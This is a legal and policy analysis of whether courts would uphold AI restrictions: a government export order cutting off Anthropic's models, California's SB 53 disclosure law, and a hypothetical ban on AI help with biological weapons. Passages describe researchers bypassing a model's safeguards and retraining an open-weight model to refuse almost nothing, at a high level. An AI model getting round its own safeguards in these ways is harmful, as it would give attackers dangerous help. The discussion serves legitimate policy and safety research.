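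The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had run such comparisons on earlier models. In its first results, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of expert-level cybersecurity tasks and Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, passed 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security expert Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use GPT-5.5. He also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when the user gave it more help.

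Later results favor the government. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks against small, undefended networks that the attacker had already entered. It completed the first in six of 10 attempts, compared with three of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the newer version also completed the second simulation, which no model had completed before, three times. Neither set of results covers Mythos 5, and the order cut off the institute's access to the new models, interrupting its work on them.

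Anthropic's marketing would also help the government, because the company wrote that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model".

The answer depends on what a court compares. Rival models could almost certainly do what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers, but they probably could not match Mythos 5 without safeguards. Officials would presumably say they were worried about Mythos 5's capabilities without safeguards, because Fable 5 contains the same underlying model and researchers had found a bypass within three days of its launch. Anthropic would answer that a foreign spy using this bypass would get only the minor findings. It said that nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, and that the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

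On June 18, four members of the House asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one developer, whether unrestricted open-weight models had it too, and whether officials had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). A judge deciding whether the rival models were comparable would need the same information.

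### How strictly a court might review the order

If Anthropic had sued under the First Amendment, a judge might have avoided the constitutional question by ruling that Congress never authorized controls on remote access. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute and other statutes. But the Ninth Circuit held in the printable-gun litigation that Congress had barred courts from reviewing some export-control decisions. If a court extended that holding to the Anthropic order, constitutional claims could matter more, because Congress can't as easily bar courts from hearing them.

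The government would argue that the order was content neutral because it mentioned no topic and controlled a product according to who received it. This approach has some precedent from the 1990s, when the United States treated encryption software as a munition. The legal scholar Peter Swire draws this comparison in Scientific American. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that encryption source code is speech but that export controls on it should face only intermediate scrutiny.

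The way the dispute ended suggests otherwise. TikTok could not escape the law against it by changing its videos, but Anthropic got its models back after it changed which requests Fable 5 would answer. The order therefore seems to have depended at least partly on the content of the model's answers, which makes strict scrutiny a real possibility. A court might also object that the order required Anthropic to get permission in advance, without published criteria for granting it, which would let officials favor companies they liked.

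Overinclusiveness would be a problem at either level. An order meant to keep the models from Chinese and Russian spies also cut off Canadian programmers, British safety researchers and practically every American customer. Anthropic had little choice about cutting off the Americans, because the order took effect at once and threatened criminal penalties, though the government could argue that the company chose to do so.

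### Signs of pretext

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been in a dispute since the winter. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In late February, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

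On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains why she did not believe the government's security rationale. Hegseth had complained of the company's "arrogance", and a department memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic *essential* to national security a few days before the measures, and his department kept negotiating a contract with the company after them. Anthropic's narrower case over the designation was pending in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

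A judge reviewing the June order could take the history into account, although Lin's ruling is not about that order. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to kick Anthropic "out of our building". Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities.

The evidence of pretext is still weaker than it was in February. Amazon's report gave officials a specific reason to act when they did, and Anthropic had not recently embarrassed them in public. Commerce lifted the controls fairly quickly after Anthropic dealt with the bypass. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order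 was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

Under the test Lin applied, a company must first show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government must then prove that it *would* have done the same anyway, not merely that it could have. In June it might have met that burden by pointing to Amazon's report. But GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws and stayed on the market, so the government would have to show that Fable 5 was more dangerous because a more serious bypass might unlock Mythos-level abilities.

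### Whether the shutdown made anyone safer

If the only danger was the one Amazon's researchers demonstrated, the order did almost nothing to reduce it. Someone who lost Fable 5 on the evening of June 12 could open GPT-5.5 and find the same vulnerabilities. Kaplan's burning pasture example is little help to the government here, because a hacker gains nothing from a second tool that finds the same flaw.

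The order may have done more good by preventing something nobody had shown to be possible. Someone might have found a much wider bypass during those 18 days and used Fable 5 for attacks that no other public model could support. The benefit of the shutdown depends on how likely that was and how much worse the attacks would have been. Officials could defend the shutdown even if the probability was small, as long as the possible damage was large enough, but they published no estimate of either.

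They would also have to subtract the harm to defenders from the order's benefits. The people who protect banks and power grids use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. The security experts argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). If they were right, the order made cyberattacks more likely to succeed, and it would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Nobody measured this effect, and under strict scrutiny the government would bear the risk of that uncertainty.

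The government might argue instead that the order worked as leverage. Anthropic improved its classifier and promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and faster reports of serious bypasses. The improved classifier is a modest gain, since it blocks something other models will still do and refuses more harmless coding requests than before. Earlier testing could be more valuable. But judges may be reluctant to count concessions a company made to regain permission to speak in the order's favor.

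### The government's best answers

Officials could defend the timing by saying they had to act before they knew everything. A model that millions of people could use had a hole in its safeguards, and a White House official called the export controls "a last resort" after hours of trying to get Anthropic to cooperate (IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). A judge would probably forgive a thin record on June 12. But this defense would weaken within days, because testing whether GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws does not take long. Officials should have had an answer by June 26, when Lutnick kept the controls on Fable 5.

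The government might also have relied on secret evidence, such as intelligence that a foreign agency was already trying to exploit Fable 5. Courts defer to the government's national security judgments, as they did in *TikTok*, and a judge can read classified documents in private. But the Supreme Court decided *TikTok* on the public record, and Justice Gorsuch was pleased that it had not considered evidence the company's lawyers could not see. Secret evidence would do little to settle whether rival models were comparable, since anyone with access to those models can test them.

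The government's most persuasive argument is that it may begin with the strongest model. *Williams-Yulee* allows it to start with its most pressing concern, and Anthropic itself ranked Mythos 5 above every other model at hacking. This argument explains the controls on Mythos 5 well, but it explains those on Fable 5 only if the bypass, or another one likely to follow, came close to unlocking Mythos 5's capabilities. Amazon's findings don't show that, and the government's own testers apparently thought well of the safeguards.

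A general rule would have been easier to defend. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish technical criteria for the models that worry it, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, has proposed scoring each bypass partly by its marginal risk, meaning how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do. If officials had used a public standard like that in June, they would have had to apply it to GPT-5.5 as well or explain why that model did not meet the criteria.

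## California's SB 53: duties for the largest developers

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by private letter, so other developers could not tell whether their own models would be restricted next. California had already adopted a general rule with published thresholds, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation.

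Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and report dangers. It does not bar them from releasing a model or prohibit any answer a model might give. No court is known to have decided whether SB 53 violates the First Amendment, but a lawsuit over another California law, on AI training data, gives some indication of how strictly courts would review SB 53.

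### Thresholds and duties

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Any company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The main duties below come from the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of AGORA's online archive of AI laws.

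| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Also publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part |
| Safety plan | No duty | Publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it and review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | Same |
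| Models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months |
| Employees who report dangers | Do not silence or punish them | Also provide an anonymous channel |
| Fines for breaking the publishing and reporting duties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A developer must follow its framework as well as publish it. If the developer commits in the framework to certain safeguards before release, the state can fine it for releasing a model without them. But the developer writes the framework itself and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

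SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. A developer must issue a report when it makes a frontier model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. The definition of a frontier developer has no geographic limit, so a Chinese company that released a large enough model would apparently have to issue a report too. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and could probably do little if the company did no business in California.

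SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. This exception is much narrower than an exemption for every federal contractor. California also has an innocent reason for it, since states have little power to interfere with federal operations.

### Why rival models don't count as public sources

Frontier frameworks and risk summaries cover "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

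The definition excludes risks from information in a model's answers if the public can already get that information in "substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is any AI model trained on broad data and designed for general use, however little computing power was used to train it.

A chatbot's explanation of how to make a toxin doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if a library book or a page found through a search engine gives much the same explanation. It can still count if the only other source is a free open-weight model. A developer therefore can't exclude a risk from the definition by pointing to a rival's model. Anthropic made that kind of comparison in June, when it cited GPT-5.5 and Kimi to argue that Fable 5 added no danger.

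The vetoed SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than the models it covered and their derivatives. A capable model too small for the bill to cover would therefore have counted as a public source, like a book, whereas under SB 53 it doesn't.

SB 53 avoids a circular argument by comparing each model with books and websites rather than with other models. Suppose three frontier models would each give a terrorist the same help, which is available nowhere else. If each developer could point to the other two models, none would have a risk to report, even though the terrorist could get help from any of them. Under SB 53, all three developers have to report the risk.

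The wording leaves some hard cases. If someone posts a chatbot's dangerous answer on a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so one such post could remove the information from the definition for every developer. An AI-written summary at the top of a search page presumably doesn't count as a public source, but the pages it links to do. A specialized biology model might count as one, because it isn't designed for general use. The phrase "substantially similar form" suggests that scattered papers are not enough if the chatbot's contribution is to combine them, which is close to Judge Warren's view of the hydrogen bomb article.

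The exclusion helps California with overinclusiveness, because SB 53 doesn't treat a chatbot as dangerous for repeating an encyclopedia.

The definition helps less with underinclusiveness, because a legislature can't settle whether an unregulated source does comparable harm by defining a term. California can easily explain why it disregards rivals above the computing threshold, since they have to report too. But if a smaller open-weight model gives the same help, the law's coverage has a gap, whatever the definition excludes.

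### What the thresholds leave out

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less of it. A company might use 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold, to train a model that matches an older one trained with twice as many. It could release that model without telling California anything, even though the older model's developer had to publish a report.

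The legislature anticipated this in its findings. It wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Under *Williams-Yulee*, this is good evidence that the law is an honest first step. But once those models pose such risks, a regulated developer could cite the same finding to show that California recognized the danger and did not address it.

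SB 53 provides for a yearly review, but it might not close the gap. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they keep applying to models and developers at the frontier. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen stays just as dangerous after the frontier moves past it. If the department recommended a higher threshold to keep up with the newest models, and the legislature agreed, the law would stop covering some models it covers now.

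The best defense of California's computing threshold is that a report on a frontier model can serve as an early warning. New abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models and later in smaller ones. If a developer reports that its newest model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure, officials learn what open-weight models may be able to do in a year or two. The report is useful even if smaller developers publish nothing.

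The $500 million revenue threshold is harder to connect with danger, since a model doesn't become safer because its developer earns less. The argument for it is that the extra duties would take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If they cost a hypothetical $2 million a year, that would be 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and 10 percent for one with revenue of $20 million. But a startup with billions of dollars from investors and few customers would also escape the duties, although it could easily afford them. Total spending might have separated rich developers from poor ones more accurately.

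Courts would also look at whom the thresholds single out, as they did in *Minneapolis Star* and *TikTok*. SB 53 burdens the richest companies, which have the means to lobby the state legislature, and its round-number thresholds don't appear to target a particular critic of the state. The lack of fines for smaller frontier developers is harder to defend. California considered these companies' incident reports important enough to require, but SB 53 gives the state no power to fine a company that fails to submit one.

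### Three tests for a duty to speak

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. A disclosure law dictates what a company says, so courts usually treat it as content based and start from strict scrutiny, but they apply more lenient tests to some commercial speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes two of these tests, each named after a Supreme Court case.

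*Central Hudson* is a form of intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. *Zauderer* is even easier for the government to satisfy. It allows a state to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

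*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio required such advertisements to mention that a losing client might still have to pay court costs. The lawyer argued that this rule was underinclusive. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in a footnote, writing that governments may generally attack problems "piecemeal" unless the rights at stake are so fundamental that strict scrutiny applies. A court reviewing SB 53 under *Zauderer* would probably be quick to reject an objection that its thresholds are underinclusive.

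Even under a stricter test, disclosure laws have an advantage over bans. Suppose two chatbots give equally dangerous help and a state regulates only one. If the state makes that chatbot refuse, an attacker can use the other, and the rule prevents nothing. If the state instead requires the chatbot's developer to publish a safety report, readers still get all the information in it, whether or not the other company publishes one.

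This advantage depends on how California describes its interest. If the interest is informing the public about the most advanced models, the reports advance it directly, but if it is preventing mass deaths, the reports help only when somebody acts on them, and dangerous models that nobody has to report on matter more. The legislature said it intended to create "more transparency", which suggests the first description, though its findings also discuss biological attacks and AI hacking.

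### xAI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used for training. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources of the data, its size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. The law exempts certain systems used for security, aircraft and national defense. It has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

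xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it argued that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets to competitors and deserved strict scrutiny. It also argued that customers care how well a model performs, not what data went into it, so the disclosures wouldn't help them.

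xAI did not call AB 2013 underinclusive in its First Amendment argument, and it did not cite *Brown*, *Reed* or *Williams-Yulee*. But it made a related argument about the exemptions, claiming that California let developers of security, aviation and military models keep their data secret because the state favored those purposes. This resembles the pretext inference. The company did not argue that the exempt systems harmed consumers as much as Grok did, and such an argument would have been difficult, since few people choose a chatbot by comparing it with software that flies an airplane.

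On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Riverside, California, refused to block AB 2013. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the training-data summaries it requires help people decide which model to use. A buyer might want to know, for example, whether a developer trained its model on medical data. He saw nothing in the statute suggesting that California wanted to influence the models' views.

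He then applied *Central Hudson*. He was inclined to think the disclosures would pass the *Zauderer* test, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Still, he wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use or that the law demanded more than necessary.

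xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It again asked for strict scrutiny and argued that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California answered that AB 2013 gives consumers facts about a product, which is "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). A group of nonprofits and scholars led by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) supported the state, comparing the summary to an ingredient label and urging the court to use *Zauderer*. Popular AI does not mention underinclusiveness in its account of the appeal.

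The judges heard arguments on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28. It is deciding only whether to block the law while the case continues, but its choice of test could affect many other statutes. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and similar measures in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. However, a spokesperson for one of the groups opposing xAI put the company's chance of winning at "probably pretty low."

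The Supreme Court could change the rules on compelled speech first. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain price increases. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, while Judge Bea thought the law compelled noncommercial speech and failed strict scrutiny (*Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*). The industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, and on June 22, 2026, the justices invited the federal government's views. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) cites an estimate that the Court eventually takes 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which it invites the government's views.

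xAI filed a brief in that case too. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), it warned that under the Ninth Circuit's approach a state could make Hermès explain who gets to buy its most coveted handbags. If the Supreme Court agreed that a company doesn't engage in commercial speech merely because the state makes it describe its products, Bernal's reasoning would lose much of its support.

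### How SB 53 differs from the training-data law

In some ways SB 53 is easier to defend than AB 2013. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity. They can satisfy the reporting rules with the model cards that many already publish. xAI told Bernal that reports from developers or outside testers are far more useful to consumers than lists of data. xAI was referring to reports on how well models work, but SB 53 also requires developers to summarize tests of a model rather than its training data.

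The commercial-speech argument is weaker for SB 53. Bernal reasoned that customers use training-data summaries to choose between products. A business might reasonably want to know how well a developer guards its model weights, but hardly anyone chooses a chatbot based on whether it could help someone else make nerve gas. The risk summaries are mainly useful to officials, researchers and the general public.

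The required disclosures also call for judgment. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online services report on risks to children, because companies had to "opine on" those risks. It also applied strict scrutiny to a law that made social media companies report how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. Sokhansanj and Arnold also describe rulings against mandatory cancer warnings for two chemicals, in which scientific debate over the danger was enough to make the warnings controversial. Experts disagree at least as much about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

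More recently, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risks (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). That result suggests courts could treat the parts of SB 53 differently. A model's release date and the languages it supports are facts, and the results of a particular test are nearly as factual, but an assessment of whether a model could contribute to 50 deaths is a prediction.

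California could answer that SB 53 doesn't tell developers what to conclude. A developer that considers its model safe can say so and explain why, whereas a cancer warning makes a company call its own product dangerous. The statute also lets each developer set the thresholds it uses to assess its models. This answer is fairly strong, but the social media companies won even though they, too, were reporting on their own policies. The legislature made the statute's provisions severable, so the rest could survive if a court struck down only the risk summaries.

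If strict scrutiny applied, California would have to justify its thresholds. The early-warning argument explains why the state starts with the largest models. The revenue threshold would be harder to justify, because two developers can have equally capable models and only one has to publish its risk assessments. The state would need evidence that the cost of publishing would have hurt smaller developers, and it might have to explain why it did not ask them for a shorter summary.

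### If California barred release

If California amended SB 53 to forbid large frontier developers to release any model that posed a catastrophic risk, the level of scrutiny courts applied would depend partly on which risk the state cited. A ban on models that give expert-level help with weapons would depend on what a model tells its users, so a court could well call it content based and apply strict scrutiny. The state would have a better argument for intermediate scrutiny if it banned models that carry out cyberattacks on their own, because that ban would depend more on what a model does. If developers needed a state official's permission before each release, they could also challenge the law as a prior restraint.

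*Zauderer* would no longer help the state, because the state would be restricting speech instead of requiring a company to add facts to it. xAI has already challenged a Minnesota ban on tools that create fake nude images of people, arguing that it is a content-based restriction. In September 2026 a judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026)). The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing, so the ruling is weak evidence of how courts will judge bans on AI capabilities.

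The gaps in coverage would matter much more under a release ban, because attackers could switch to a model the ban didn't cover. The early-warning argument would no longer apply, since officials would learn nothing about new abilities from a ban alone. The cost to small companies would be a poor reason to let them release a model the state considered too dangerous for a large company to release.

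The public-information exclusion would also be harder to defend in a release ban. Because the exclusion ignores rival models, a developer subject to a disclosure law may have to describe a risk that other models pose too. A ban with the same exclusion could keep a model from the public even though an unregulated model already gives the same dangerous answers. California would then have to prove that the ban still prevented some attacks, and the statute's definition of catastrophic risk would not remove that burden.

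## A hypothetical ban on AI help with biological weapons

SB 53 makes developers report dangerous abilities but lets them release their models anyway. Suppose Congress went further and barred the largest American developers from offering any model that materially helps users make biological weapons. A developer could still offer its model if the model reliably refused requests for such help. The statute would identify the largest developers by computing power and revenue, and it would not cover open-weight models or search engines.

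The statute would probably face strict scrutiny because it would ban certain answers. The developers would argue that anyone determined to make a weapon could download an open-weight model instead. Whether they are right is partly a question of fact, and researchers published a good deal of relevant evidence in 2025 and 2026.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Researchers usually express the gap in months. They match an open-weight model with an earlier closed model (one available only through its developer's service) that performed about as well, and count the time between the two releases. Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. It had earlier estimated three months.

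The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, found a larger gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

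The gap also depends on the ability. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights later that month. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, found it well behind in hacking. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, with 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

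Hacking results don't transfer to biology. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, and warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for hacking as of October 2026. There seems to be no comparable published estimate for biology.

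The closest substitute is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which an American developer tested its own open-weight model, Beam, and 12 others. One test had 100 questions about practical laboratory work with human pathogens. A score of 31 percent was enough to beat the median expert, and all 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent. The results show that open-weight models contain a lot of biological knowledge, but they don't show how far these models trail closed frontier models, which Reflection did not include in the test.

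### Whether safeguards on open weights last

The developer of a closed model can monitor conversations, block requests and ban users. UK AISI explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute has seen "more limited progress in defending open-weight AI systems" than in defending closed ones.

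Many open-weight models refuse little even before anyone alters them. Reflection AI gave its 13 models 398 biology requests that a model should refuse. Beam refused about 65 percent of them, two other models refused 77 and 61 percent, and the remaining 10 refused 36 percent or less.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it studied what an attacker could do by altering the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers imitated a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first retrained gpt-oss until it refused almost nothing, without making it less capable. Then they trained it further to make it as good as possible at risky biology.

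They compared the altered gpt-oss with three other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than an open-weight DeepSeek model.

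OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI cited these findings in deciding to release gpt-oss.

The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the main flaw in the comparison probably worked against that interest. Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that this understates what the other open-weight models could do in an attacker's hands. A court comparing a frontier model with its open-weight rivals should therefore look at versions of those rivals that somebody has tried to make dangerous.

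### What people achieve with AI and with a search engine

Several experiments have directly compared whether a person gets further with a model's help than with a search engine, which the model's test scores don't measure.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues had 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments work on difficult written and computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with access to several AI models as with the internet alone. With the models, they also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. Despite the models' safeguards, about 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

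UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar advantage in written laboratory plans. Non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for one type of virology work, compared with the internet group. Odds differ from probability, so if 20 percent of the internet group had written feasible plans, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 percent of the AI group had done so.

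The advantage was much smaller when people had to do the work by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, which was the study's main measure, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

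This result does not prove that AI was useless. The researchers had expected about 40 percent of the AI group and 19 percent of the internet group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group tended to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

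*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, which rules out averaging 4.16 and 1.4. It also distinguishes a lone novice, who may get good advice and still fail at the physical work, from an organized group, which can pool its skills to use the same advice successfully.

None of these experiments compared a frontier model with an open-weight model without its safeguards, which is the comparison the government would need. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial that comes a little closer. In it, Claude Opus 4 improved people's results by a factor of 2.53, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 improved them by a factor of 1.70. The weaker model provided much of the benefit that the stronger one did, but both were closed models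 from the same company.

### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the idea of marginal risk prominent in the debate over open-weight models with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that researchers should ask how much an open model adds to the danger from closed models and existing technology such as the internet, given current defenses, and not only whether someone could misuse it. They found that much of the research on misuse, including in biology, had not made this comparison.

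Developers have since adopted the idea, but their baseline often includes other AI models. Reflection AI, for example, gives a model its lowest risk rating, "Limited", if the model causes no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. But this baseline rises with every release. Suppose 1 percent of attacks would succeed with a search engine, and eight open-weight models are released in turn, each raising the rate by half a percentage point. The success rate would reach 5 percent, even though every developer could truthfully say that its model added very little.

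Reflection's own trial shows the problem. It gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a plan for laboratory work with a dangerous virus, with 10 using Beam and 10 using Kimi K3, and an expert scored the plans. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85 percent of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. That conclusion is too strong for such a small trial, particularly one in which nobody worked with only a search engine. Even if both models had helped people a great deal, a comparison with Kimi K3 would have shown no added help from Beam as long as they helped equally. The next developer can now include Beam in its baseline.

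A fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI, would show the accumulated increase. That helps establish that AI assistance is dangerous at all, which bears on the direct-link requirement. But a court would also need a comparison with what people can get today to assess efficacy. If open-weight models already account for the rise from 1 percent to 5 percent, the government can't claim that restricting a frontier model would reverse it.

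### How many attacks the ban would prevent

Suppose 100 people try to make a biological weapon with the regulated model, and 5 percent of them would succeed without a ban. The ban stops the model from helping them. In the first column of results below, all 100 people switch to the best alternative. In the second, 60 switch and 40 give up. All the numbers are invented.

| Success rate with the best alternative | Successes prevented if all 100 switch | Successes prevented if 60 switch and 40 give up |
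|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 3 | 3.8 |
| 4 percent | 1 | 2.6 |
| 5 percent | 0 | 2 |

If 60 people switch to an alternative with a 4 percent chance of success, 60 × 0.04 = 2.4 attacks still succeed. The ban therefore prevents 2.6 of the original five successful attacks.

If the alternative is just as good, the ban works only by discouraging people. The 40 who give up may well be the least determined and least skilled, who would probably have failed anyway. If so, the table overstates the benefit. Some of them might also go back to a search engine. If 1 percent of the 40 succeeded that way, each figure in the last column would fall by 0.4.

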